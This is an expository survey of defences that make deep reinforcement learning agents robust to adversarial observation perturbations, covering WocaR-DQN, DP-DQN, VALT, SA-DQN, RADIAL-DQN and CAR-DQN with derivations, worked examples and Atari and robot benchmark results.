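An earlier way to learn the return under the worst attack was alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to harm the agent, then trains the agent against it, and repeats. The attacker needs its own experience of the game, which Liang and colleagues considered too resource-intensive for Atari. They instead trained an extra network to estimate this return from steps already in the replay buffer. They called the DQN version WocaR-DQN, where WocaR is short for worst-case-aware robust.

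### The worst-attack Bellman operator

The harm that an attack can do in a state depends on which actions it can cause there. For a fixed policy $\pi$, Liang and colleagues defined the set of inducible actions as

$$\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,\pi) = \{a : \pi(\hat{s}) = a \text{ for some } \hat{s}\in B(s)\}.$$

If the action in a state is certified, the set contains only that action. In a less stable state it may contain two or three, and the attacker can cause whichever does the most damage. The budget applies separately to each observation, so what the attacker does now doesn't limit what it can do later. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which it picks an inducible action in each state to minimise the total reward.

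The worst-attack Bellman operator expresses one step of this problem:

$$(\underline{\mathcal{T}}^{\pi}Q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\, r + \gamma \min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{adv}}(s',\pi)} Q(s',a') \,\right].$$

This operator replaces ordinary Q-learning's maximum over all actions with a minimum over the actions the attacker can induce. It treats the first action $a$ as given, and the attacker interferes from the next state on.

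The operator is a contraction. Suppose two estimates $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ differ by at most $d$ everywhere. At the action where $Q_1$ is lowest, $Q_2$ is at most $d$ higher, so the minimum of $Q_2$ exceeds the minimum of $Q_1$ by at most $d$. The same argument works with $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ swapped, so the two minima differ by at most $d$. The reward is the same in both updates and cancels, averaging over next states cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces it to at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 69 applications of the operator at least halve the largest difference between the estimates.

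A contraction has exactly one fixed point, an estimate that the operator leaves unchanged, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting estimate. Here the fixed point is the worst-attack value of each action, because the most harmful attacker always causes the inducible action with the lowest worst-attack value, and so these values satisfy the equation. The worst-attack value of a state is the lowest value among its inducible actions.

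The proof compares minima over the same set, which requires the policy to stay fixed. The policy changes during training, and the set changes with it, so the theorem does not establish that WocaR-DQN converges.

Unlike Oikarinen and colleagues' Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which ranks the possible actions by their ordinary Q-values, the worst-attack value takes later attacks into account.

### One update by hand

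Finding exactly which actions an attacker can induce would mean checking every permitted observation. Liang and colleagues instead used interval bounds on the network's outputs, and listed an action as inducible if its upper bound exceeded the lower bound of every other action.

| Action | Limits on the acting network's output | Worst-attack value | Inducible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 4 | yes |
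| 2 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 to 1.5 | −5 | no |

The third action would be the most harmful, but no permitted observation can make the agent choose it, because its output never rises above 1.5 and the second action's never falls below 2.5. The lowest value among the other two actions is 1, so with a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

If the attacker could cause the third action, the target would be 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5. The target is therefore sensitive to how tight the bounds are. If looser bounds put the third action's upper limit at 2.6, the action would join the list and the target would fall by 5.4, even though the attacker would be no stronger.

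Interval bounds can only add to the list of actions an attack could cause, so solving the equation with them gives a value at or below the true worst-attack value. Liang and colleagues considered this an advantage over learned attackers, which may miss the best attack and make an agent look safer than it is. But the guarantee applies only to the exact solution, and a network that approximates it by regression can give values that are too high or too low.

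### Three networks and a training loop

WocaR-DQN trains an ordinary Q-network $Q_v$, a worst-attack network $\underline{Q}$ and a robust network $Q_r$, which chooses the agent's actions. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The robust network picks the action with its highest output, apart from some random exploration, and the buffer stores the result.
2. The ordinary network updates on a batch from the buffer with the usual DQN target, using a slowly changing copy $Q_{v'}$ for the next-state values.
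3. Interval bounds on the robust network's outputs give the list of inducible actions in each next state.
4. The algorithm finds the listed action with the lowest worst-attack value and moves the worst-attack network towards the resulting target.
5. The ordinary network's outputs give each state an importance weight.
6. The robust network updates towards a blend of the ordinary and worst-attack values. An added penalty, borrowed from the single-network defence SA-DQN, discourages it from changing its action within the budget.

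The value updates use only true observations, which avoids the corrupted targets of direct adversarial training. The attacker affects the updates only through the minimum in step 4, which is not part of the ordinary network's targets. The robust network's outputs are not used as next-state values and affect the targets only through the list of inducible actions. The robust network resembles the RS-DQN student in this respect, but it learns values instead of copying actions, so it cannot widen the gaps between its outputs as freely.

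The penalty and the worst-attack network support each other. An attacker can induce fewer actions in a policy that is harder to change, which raises the policy's worst-attack values. In the algorithm as printed, however, the worst-attack network computes its targets from its own current weights, without the slowly changing copy that stabilises the ordinary network.

The importance weight makes the penalty stronger in states where a mistake is costly:

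$$w(s) = \max_a Q_v(s,a) - \min_a Q_v(s,a).$$

If three actions have ordinary values of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, the weight is 1.5 before the algorithm normalises it. If the values are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the weight is 0.02. When Liang and colleagues ranked sampled states from Pong, the one with the highest weight showed the ball close to the agent's paddle. The weighting addresses Behzadan and Hsu's complaint about treating all states alike.

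The weight also has limits. It counts actions that no attacker can cause, and it relies on the ordinary network, whose values assume the agent plays well afterwards. Just before the route that passes the bomb, every action may be fine for an unattacked agent, so the weight would be low even though the decision matters a great deal under attack.

### A conflict over the blended target

Liang and colleagues print the robust network's target as

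$$y^r = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[\kappa\, Q_{v'}(s',a') + (1-\kappa)\,\underline{Q}(s',a')\right].$$

The weight $\kappa$ stays at 0 for the first 2 million steps and then grows to 0.5 over the next 4 million. According to the formula, the robust network would therefore at first learn only from the worst-attack network, before that network has learned anything useful. It would then give the ordinary values more weight as training went on.

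The rest of the paper contradicts this formula. According to the text, a higher $\kappa$ makes the policy give more weight to its worst-attack value, and in the general form of the loss $\kappa$ multiplies the worst-attack term. The two weights in the formula are probably swapped. Liang and colleagues had printed the same formula in an earlier workshop version, so the conflict did not arise during the final revision.

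At the start of training, the likely intended version ranks the two routes home by their ordinary values, 10 and 9, which favours the route past the bomb. The printed version ranks them by their worst-attack values, −40 and 7, which favours the longer route. When $\kappa$ reaches 0.5, both versions give −15 and 8, so the final target is the same and only the earlier targets differ. For reimplementing this step, the released code is a better guide than the printed formula.

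### Results on four Atari games

Liang and colleagues trained WocaR-DQN for 6 million frames on Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner, and compared it with their own runs of the single-network defences SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. They attacked the agents with ten-step PGD, MinBest (Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack) and PA-AD, training each PA-AD attacker for 5 million frames. The table gives average scores, with attack budgets of 1/255 and 3/255.

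| Game and agent | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | MinBest, 1/255 | MinBest, 3/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 13.2 |
| Pong, WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 18.3 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
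| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 10.8 |
| Freeway, WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 29.6 | 19.8 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
| Bank Heist, SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,148 | 1,024 | 1,054 | 489 |
| Bank Heist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,178 | 1,176 | 1,049 | 928 | 1,035 | 508 |
| Bank Heist, WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,192 | 1,045 | 1,096 | 754 |
| Road Runner, SA-DQN | 44,638 | 43,970 | 20,678 | 39,736 | 4,214 | 38,432 | 5,516 |
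| Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 44,605 | 38,576 | 38,060 | 8,476 | 36,310 | 1,290 |
| Road Runner, WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 44,079 | 38,720 | 40,758 | 10,545 | 38,954 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN had the highest score under PA-AD in every game at both budgets. Its lead was clearest in Bank Heist at 3/255, where it kept 62% of its clean score, against 39% for SA-DQN and 43% for RADIAL-DQN. At 1/255, the three agents had similar scores in every game except Freeway.

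Liang and colleagues stressed that WocaR-DQN scored 539% more than RADIAL-DQN in Road Runner under PA-AD. The figure is correct but flattering, because RADIAL-DQN kept almost none of its score. SA-DQN did better than RADIAL-DQN under the same attack, and WocaR-DQN beat it by 49%. All three agents lost most of their clean score, including WocaR-DQN, which lost 81%.

PGD evidently missed attacks on the defended agents that the simpler MinBest method found, so its scores make these agents look more robust than they are. PGD takes ten steps and MinBest takes one, so PGD should do at least as much damage. It did against undefended agents, which scored −21.0 under PGD and −7.4 under MinBest in Pong at 1/255. But MinBest did more damage than PGD against all three defended agents, especially in Road Runner, where WocaR-DQN scored 38,720 under PGD and 10,545 under MinBest at the larger budget.

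Some of the figures also look wrong. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN have the same mean and standard deviation in Bank Heist under PGD at 3/255, 1,176 ± 63, which suggests a copying error. WocaR-DQN's mean score of 20.8 in Pong under MinBest has a reported standard deviation of 3.3, but Pong scores must lie between −21 and 21, which limits the standard deviation at that mean to about 3.2. Liang and colleagues also report 50 test games in one place and 1,000 in another for the same results.

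None of this casts doubt on the Bank Heist result, since a lead of about 250 points is many standard errors even with 50 games. Variation between training runs is a more serious source of uncertainty. Liang and colleagues trained 30 agents with each method and reported one with middling performance. This avoids picking a lucky agent, but the standard deviations then describe how one agent's score varies between games, not how much training runs differ.

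Training took about 18 hours for WocaR-DQN, 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware. WocaR-DQN's two additional networks therefore add little to its training time.

### Which part of the method helps

Liang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately only on PPO agents that controlled simulated robots. In those tests, the worst-attack estimates rose and fell with the agents' scores under PA-AD. Because training normalises the rewards, the estimates and scores were on different scales, so the comparison does not establish that the estimates are lower bounds. Removing the importance weight made the agents less robust, and adding it to SA-PPO, the PPO version of SA-DQN, made that defence more robust. Agents trained without the stability penalty still did better than ATLA's agents on Hopper.

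Liang and colleagues also trained PPO agents with 40 values of $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Higher values raised the score under attack and lowered the clean score, so the worst-attack term evidently affected these policies.

These findings may not carry over to DQN. The PPO version has a policy network instead of the robust Q-network, and it computes the importance weight partly from worst-attack values. The published results don't show how much of WocaR-DQN's lead in Bank Heist comes from the worst-attack network and how much from the importance weight, which a single-network defence could also use. The obvious comparison would be with SA-DQN plus that weight.

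The results for the simulated robots have also been hard to reproduce. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) reran the PPO version in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. Under PA-AD, it scored 2,643 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, compared with the 4,269 that Liang and colleagues had reported. It also scored lower than originally reported on the four-legged Ant (896 compared with 3,164), but higher on the walking robot Walker2d (4,376 compared with 2,722). The differences go in both directions, which suggests that chance in training matters a lot, although the two groups also trained their attackers separately.

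Liang and colleagues made one comparison with a learned attacker on Atari, using A2C, another method that trains a policy directly. In Bank Heist under PA-AD at 3/255, their A2C agent scored 879, an agent trained alternately with a PA-AD attacker scored 757, and an undefended agent scored 314. This supports the claim that an estimate from stored steps can replace a trained attacker, but the comparison covers only one game.

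### Choosing for the worst possible true state

WocaR-DQN learns what to do in each true state and relies on the penalty to keep that choice stable when the observation changes. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, saw a mismatch here, because the deployed agent never knows the true state. Their agent treats the observation $\hat{s}$ as evidence about where it might be, and picks the action whose worst value over all possible true states is highest:

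$$\pi(\hat{s}) = \arg\max_a \min_{\bar{s}\in B(\hat{s})} Q(\bar{s},a).$$

Suppose the agent could be in either of two places. Going right is worth 10 in the first and −40 in the second, where there is a bomb. Going up is worth 7 in the first and 6 in the second. A greedy agent that trusts its observation may go right. The pessimistic agent compares the worst value of each action, −40 for right and 6 for up, and goes up.

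This rule is more cautious than it needs to be. The observation can lie a full budget away from the true state, and the imagined worst state another budget beyond that, so the agent may guard against a state twice the budget away from where it really is. Sun and Zheng bounded the resulting loss for a version of their algorithm that knows the game's rules. In the limit, the gap to the best unattacked values is at most

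$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 2\varepsilon\gamma\left(l_r + l_p |S| \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change between nearby states, $|S|$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. For Atari this is far too loose to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the first factor is 19,900. Even if $l_r$ were 1 and $l_p$ were 0, a budget of 1/255 would give a bound of about 155, although values can differ by at most 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

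Sun and Zheng also showed why a contraction proof for a fixed policy doesn't establish that updates contract during training, when the policy changes. In a small example with three states that the agent can't tell apart, two estimates differ by at most 10. Because they lead to different policies, one update changes this difference to $11\gamma$, which is an increase to 10.89 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The example concerns their own algorithm, but WocaR-DQN also derives its policy from a network that is still learning.

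### Beliefs about the true state

Past observations can reduce the uncertainty about the true state. Sun and Zheng's method keeps a set of possible true states, called a belief. After each action, it computes which states the agent could have reached from that set and discards those too far from the new observation. Suppose an agent on a line sees itself at position 5, and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 2. The agent could be anywhere from 3 to 7. It moves one place right, to somewhere between 4 and 8, and now sees itself at 9, which implies a position between 7 and 11. Only 7 and 8 fit both observations.

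Computing exact beliefs is impractical for large problems, so Sun and Zheng built two approximations. BP-DQN, for compact inputs such as coordinates, uses a recurrent network to propose several possible true states from the history of observations and actions. DP-DQN, for pixels, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, which has learned what unattacked frames look like.

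DP-DQN exploits a weakness of the usual Atari attack. Pong's screen has a white bar whose brightness is always 236 out of 255, but an attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads its pixels between 221 and 251. No real frame looks like that. DP-DQN adds a little noise to the observation and removes it with the diffusion model several times, and the cleaned frames serve as the belief. The Q-network's target then becomes

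$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\min_{m\in M} Q(m,a';\theta^-),$$

where $M$ is the set of cleaned frames for the next state.

Sun and Zheng trained DP-DQN at a budget of 1/255 and tested the same agents at budgets up to 15/255. Each score comes from ten games. The table shows results under PA-AD for the standard diffusion model and a faster one.

| Game and agent | Clean | PA-AD, 3/255 | PA-AD, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
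| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 18.7 | −20.0 |
| Pong, WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 19.7 | −21.0 |
| Pong, DP-DQN, standard | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| Pong, DP-DQN, faster | 20.8 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Freeway, DP-DQN, standard | 28.8 | 28.3 | 28.8 |
| Freeway, DP-DQN, faster | 31.2 | 31.4 | 28.9 |

The scores for SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN at 3/255 match those reported by Liang and colleagues, including the standard deviations, so Sun and Zheng probably reused them. At 15/255 the two older defences fail completely in Pong, but DP-DQN is barely affected.

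WocaR-DQN's score in Freeway rose from 12.3 to 21.6 even though the attacker had a larger budget. Sun and Zheng found that at this budget the agent moved forward whatever the screen showed, which earns about 21 crossings. Under PA-AD at 3/255, WocaR-DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN all scored well below that baseline.

Sun and Zheng concluded from further tests that the agent needs both pessimism and beliefs. Their results support this well in a grid world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under PGD with a large budget, the agent averaged −71 with pessimism alone, 46 with beliefs alone and 176 with both. In Pong, pessimism contributed little or nothing, and nearly all of DP-DQN's robustness came from cleaning the image with a diffusion model. An ordinary DQN with the diffusion model scored 18.8 under PA-AD at 15/255, and the full method scored 19.3, a difference of about one standard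 error.

WocaR-DQN did badly in the grid world, although this environment is close to the example that motivated the method. It averaged −63 even without an attack, compared with 156.5 for an undefended DQN, and tended to wander or walk into the bomb. Sun and Zheng suspected that the causes were loose interval bounds and the mismatch between true and altered observations. They trained this agent themselves, so poor tuning is another possible cause.

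DP-DQN is slow to act because the diffusion model has to run before every decision, although the faster model helps. Its robustness also depends on attacks producing frames that look impossible. Sun and Zheng left open how well their agents would withstand an attacker that tries to manipulate the belief itself.

### Training against a virtual attacker

Nakanishi and colleagues returned to training the agent against an attacker, but without needing the attacker to play in the environment. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), works for agents with continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and a Q-function from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.

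The method relies on the attacker's reward being the negative of the agent's, which makes the attacker's value function the negative of the agent's too. Once the agent has learned how good each action is under attack, the attacker does not need to learn a separate value function. It only has to find the observations that lead the agent to bad actions.

Nakanishi and colleagues also softened the attacker by penalising it for straying too far from random noise. One form of this penalty gives an exact formula for the attacker's behaviour:

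$$\nu^*(\hat{s}\mid s) \propto p(\hat{s}\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-V^{\pi}(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\right).$$

Here $p$ is uniform noise within the budget, and $V^{\pi}(s,\hat{s})$ is the value of being in state $s$ while the policy sees $\hat{s}$. A larger constant $\alpha$ makes the attacker gentler. Suppose two altered observations lead to values of 10 and 8. The attacker shows the more harmful one 88% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, but only 55% of the time with $\alpha = 10$.

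One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a small model to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, uses PGD to search for the worst observation, shows it with a fixed probability, and otherwise shows random noise. For both, Nakanishi and colleagues proved that the value update is a contraction for a fixed policy, as Liang and colleagues did for theirs. Interval bounds may include actions that no attacker can cause, which tends to make the estimate too low, whereas a softened attacker does less damage than the worst one, which tends to make it too high.

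Nakanishi and colleagues tested four simulated robots with a range of attacks, including some trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives each agent's lowest average score across all the attacks. Robust-SAC adds a single-network stability penalty to SAC.

| Robot | Undefended SAC | Robust-SAC | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 |
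| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 |

The virtual attacker helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper the undefended agent was already about as robust as the rest, and on Walker2d the stability penalty alone gave the best result. A PPO agent with the same kind of penalty beat both VALT agents on Ant, scoring 3,196, but it needed 10 million steps while they needed 3 million. VALT's more consistent benefit is that it needs less training experience. On HalfCheetah it took 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for ATLA.

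Too much pessimism can still ruin training. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when the agent acted only on altered observations while collecting experience, but an even mix of altered and true observations generally worked well. Behzadan and Munir had seen a similar pattern in DQNs eight years earlier.

Nakanishi and colleagues did not test Atari games or DQNs, so their results support the general approach more than any particular defence for Q-networks. They also tried to combine the worst-attack network of Liang and colleagues with SAC, but the resulting agents performed inconsistently across the four robots.

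## Making a single Q-network stable instead of adding a second

In RS-DQN, A2PD and WocaR-DQN, one network picks the agent's actions and another learns their ordinary values. A single network could do both. An attacker who alters only the observation can hurt a greedy agent only by changing its action. If training keeps the Q-network's preferred action the same for every permitted observation around each state, the attacker can't hurt the agent, and a student network is unnecessary. This need not distort the training targets, because the defender can compute them from true observations and enforce stability through a separate loss term. The defender also has only one network to tune and avoids imitation errors.

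### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues formalised this view by adding the permitted set $B(s)$ to the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. They called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process.

In an ordinary decision process, at least one policy is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues used their three-state environment to prove that there may be no such policy under attack. Action 1 keeps the agent in its current state, and action 2 moves it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. The agent earns one point for leaving state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and the attacker can show it any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values under the worst attack are as follows.

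| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A policy that is best everywhere would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, which requires taking action 1 there every time. It would also have to earn at least 50 from state 1, so it must sometimes take action 2 when it observes state 1. But then the attacker can show state 1 while the agent is in state 2 or 3, and the agent will sometimes leave. No policy based on the current observation alone can meet both requirements.

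The result is limited because it depends on a strict requirement, that a policy be best from every state at once. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three states, always taking action 1 has the highest average, 66.7. Zhang and colleagues also suggested letting the policy depend on past observations, as Sun and Zheng's belief-based agents later did. Their own defence relied on a bound on the loss from an attack rather than a search for an optimal robust policy. The bound is zero if the attack cannot change any action.

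### SA-DQN's penalty

SA-DQN adds a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss. If $a^*$ is the action that the network prefers on the true observation $s$, the penalty is

$$R(s) = \max\left\{\, \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \max_{a\neq a^*} \left[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\right],\; -c \,\right\}.$$

The inner part is the largest lead in Q-value that any other action can gain over $a^*$ within the perturbation budget. If another action can lead by 0.2, the penalty is 0.2. If the smallest lead $a^*$ can have is 0.4, the penalty is −0.4, and training keeps increasing that lead until it reaches $c$. The targets use only true observations.

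Zhang and colleagues computed the inner maximum either with PGD or with a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's non-linear units with simpler bounds and gives a guaranteed upper limit on each competing action's lead in Q-value. For the relaxation, they combined interval bounds with a tighter method because training on intervals alone had a reputation for being unstable. On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 with PGD and 50 with the relaxation.

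They trained each agent for 6 million frames, leaving out the penalty for the first 1.5 million and then raising the budget gradually to 1/255. The table gives averages over 50 games, with ten-step PGD as the attack.

| Game | PGD penalty, clean | PGD penalty, attacked | Relaxation penalty, clean | Relaxation penalty, attacked | Certified actions (relaxation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
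| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| Road Runner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Plain adversarial training had left the same kind of network at or near the minimum score in all four games. SA-DQN thus shows that a single Q-network can learn to withstand PGD. The defender's method of searching for the worst observation matters a great deal, since the relaxation more than doubled the score under attack in Road Runner. SA-DQN's PGD version did not clearly beat a student trained with PGD. In Freeway, it lost about a third of its clean score under attack, whereas Fischer and colleagues' student had lost almost nothing to a shorter attack.

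The penalty also distorts the Q-values, which the designers of two-network defences had worried about. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SA-DQN requires the top action's Q-value to exceed the others by 1, regardless of the actions' true values. If those values are 0.80 and 0.79, the network can meet this requirement only by raising one output and lowering the other. The higher output then becomes part of the training target for the preceding state.

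A rough calculation shows how much the penalty can inflate Q-values. Zhang and colleagues chose its weight from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Suppose the weight is 0.01, the penalty is active in every state and the agent always takes its preferred action. For small errors the DQN loss is half the squared error, so its gradient cancels the penalty's when the output is 0.01 above its target. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this excess accumulates to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1 point. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN's predicted values with the rewards that followed in an episode of Freeway and found that it consistently overestimated them.

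### RADIAL-DQN's overlap loss

RADIAL-DQN removes most of this conflict by scaling the required lead to the actual difference in value. With $\underline{Q}$ and $\overline{Q}$ as the lower and upper interval bounds on each action's value, the loss for a stored step in which the agent took action $a$ is

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \sum_{y} D(y)\,\max\left(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(y)\right), \qquad D(y) = \max\left(0,\; Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\right).$$

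The sum runs over the other actions, and $D(y)$ is how much worse action $y$ is on the true observation. Suppose the chosen action is worth 1.0, a rival is worth 0.6, and an attack could move either value by up to 0.3. The rival's upper limit of 0.9 is 0.2 above the chosen action's lower limit of 0.7. Adding the margin, here also 0.2, gives an overlap of 0.4, and multiplying that by the 0.4 difference in value gives a loss of 0.16. If the rival were worth 0.98, the overlap would rise to 0.59 but the loss would fall to 0.012, because switching between two nearly equal actions does little harm.

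In the first case, the loss disappears once an attack can move each value by no more than 0.1. The network achieves this by narrowing the intervals, and the values can stay at 1.0 and 0.6. SA-DQN's fixed margin would keep pushing them apart. Oikarinen and colleagues gave the overlap loss a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary loss 0.8, and they bounded only the advantages, as Fischer and colleagues had done for their certified student.

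They started from Zhang and colleagues' undefended DQNs and trained them for another 4.5 million steps, raising the perturbation budget to 1/255. Each score below is the average of 20 games under a ten-step PGD attack at one of three budgets.

| Game and agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
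| Freeway, SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| Freeway, RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Bank Heist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| Bank Heist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| Road Runner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

The two defences perform similarly at the training budget, though RADIAL-DQN leads modestly in Freeway and Bank Heist. They differ much more at budgets that neither agent trained for. RADIAL-DQN also works when trained with plain intervals, whereas when Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN that way, it scored zero in Bank Heist even without an attack.

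The loss is sensitive to its margin. For simplicity, Oikarinen and colleagues used half the difference in value without tuning it, then tried other fractions afterwards. With a quarter, the clean Road Runner score fell from 44,495 to 20,385. With three quarters, it was 4,870 at every budget, and they suspected that the agent had collapsed to a simple policy. They also tried a loss based on the worst prediction error within the budget. In Freeway, that agent scored 21.75 with or without an attack, and every action was certified. This stability does not necessarily indicate skill, because an agent that always walks forward scores about the same.

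### CAR-DQN and the consistency assumption

SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both add a stability term to the ordinary loss and have to balance the two. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that the two aims are really one. They reasoned that a tiny perturbation changes the picture but not the situation behind it, which they called the intrinsic state. Their consistency assumption is that the best action stays the same throughout the permitted set:

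$$\arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } \hat{s}\in B(s).$$

An optimal robust policy then exists, and it is the ordinary optimal policy. An agent that maximises $Q^*$ takes the optimal action whatever the attacker shows it, so it gets the same return with or without an attack, and no policy could get more. Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment is not a counterexample, because the attacker there can swap states with different optimal actions.

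Ordinary DQNs also aim at $Q^*$, and Li and colleagues attribute their fragility to the fact that a small average error still leaves room for rare large ones. For example, suppose states lie along a line of length 1 and an attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.01. A network's values are correct except in 50 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.00001 wide, where they are wrong by a full point. The average error is only 0.0005, and the agent almost never meets a spike in normal play. But every state is within 0.01 of a spike, so the attacker can always find one. Li and colleagues proved that an environment exists in which no limit on the average error, however strict, prevents this kind of failure. A strict enough limit on the largest error rules it out.

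Because $Q^*$ is unknown, the distance to it cannot be measured during training, so Li and colleagues looked at the Bellman error, the gap between a network's output and its bootstrapped target. A small Bellman error in every state guarantees a small distance to $Q^*$, but that distance can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the error, or 100 times when $\gamma = 0.99$. To guarantee the right choice between actions worth 1.00 and 0.98, the network's values must be accurate to within 0.01, which requires a Bellman error below 0.0001 in every state. No Atari agent is likely to come near that, so the theory motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

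CAR-DQN's loss for a batch of stored steps is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s_i)} \left|\, r_i + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-) - Q(\hat{s},a_i;\theta) \,\right|, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{\,e_i/\lambda},$$

where $e_i$ is the maximum for step $i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ emphasise the steps with the largest errors. With $\lambda = 1$, errors of 1.1 and 0.1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. As $\lambda$ approaches zero only the largest error counts, and as it grows the loss becomes a plain average.

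The maximum alters only the input whose value is being updated, while the target uses the true next observation. CAR-DQN therefore comes close to adversarial training of a Q-network with clean targets. Li and colleagues trained one version with PGD, starting from the same undefended DQNs as Oikarinen and colleagues. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, it scored 21.0 in Pong, 33.7 in Freeway, 1,243 in Bank Heist and 43,286 in Road Runner. In their own runs of SA-DQN with PGD, the scores in the same four games were 21.0, 23.4, 966 and 20,482. Both methods scored far higher than plain adversarial training in Bank Heist and Road Runner, and avoided its minimum scores in Pong and Freeway. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of clean targets, because in plain adversarial training the attacker also disrupts the agent's play while it gathers data. But it shows that a single network can train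 on altered inputs without collapsing.

It is less clear whether the emphasis on the largest error explains the improvement. Li and colleagues compared their method with DQNs trained on the average Bellman error. Those DQNs scored at or near the minimum under attack, which Li and colleagues took as support for the theory. But the DQNs were trained only on true observations, so the comparison changes two things at once. The runs with different values of $\lambda$ separate them. The table gives scores under PGD at 1/255. All the agents except the ordinary DQN were trained with interval bounds.

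| Game | Ordinary DQN, average error | CAR-DQN, plain average | CAR-DQN, $\lambda = 1$ | CAR-DQN, largest error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | 20.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 30.9 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| Bank Heist | 27 | 1,316 | 1,357 | 1,289 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 36,760 | 48,230 | 24,540 |

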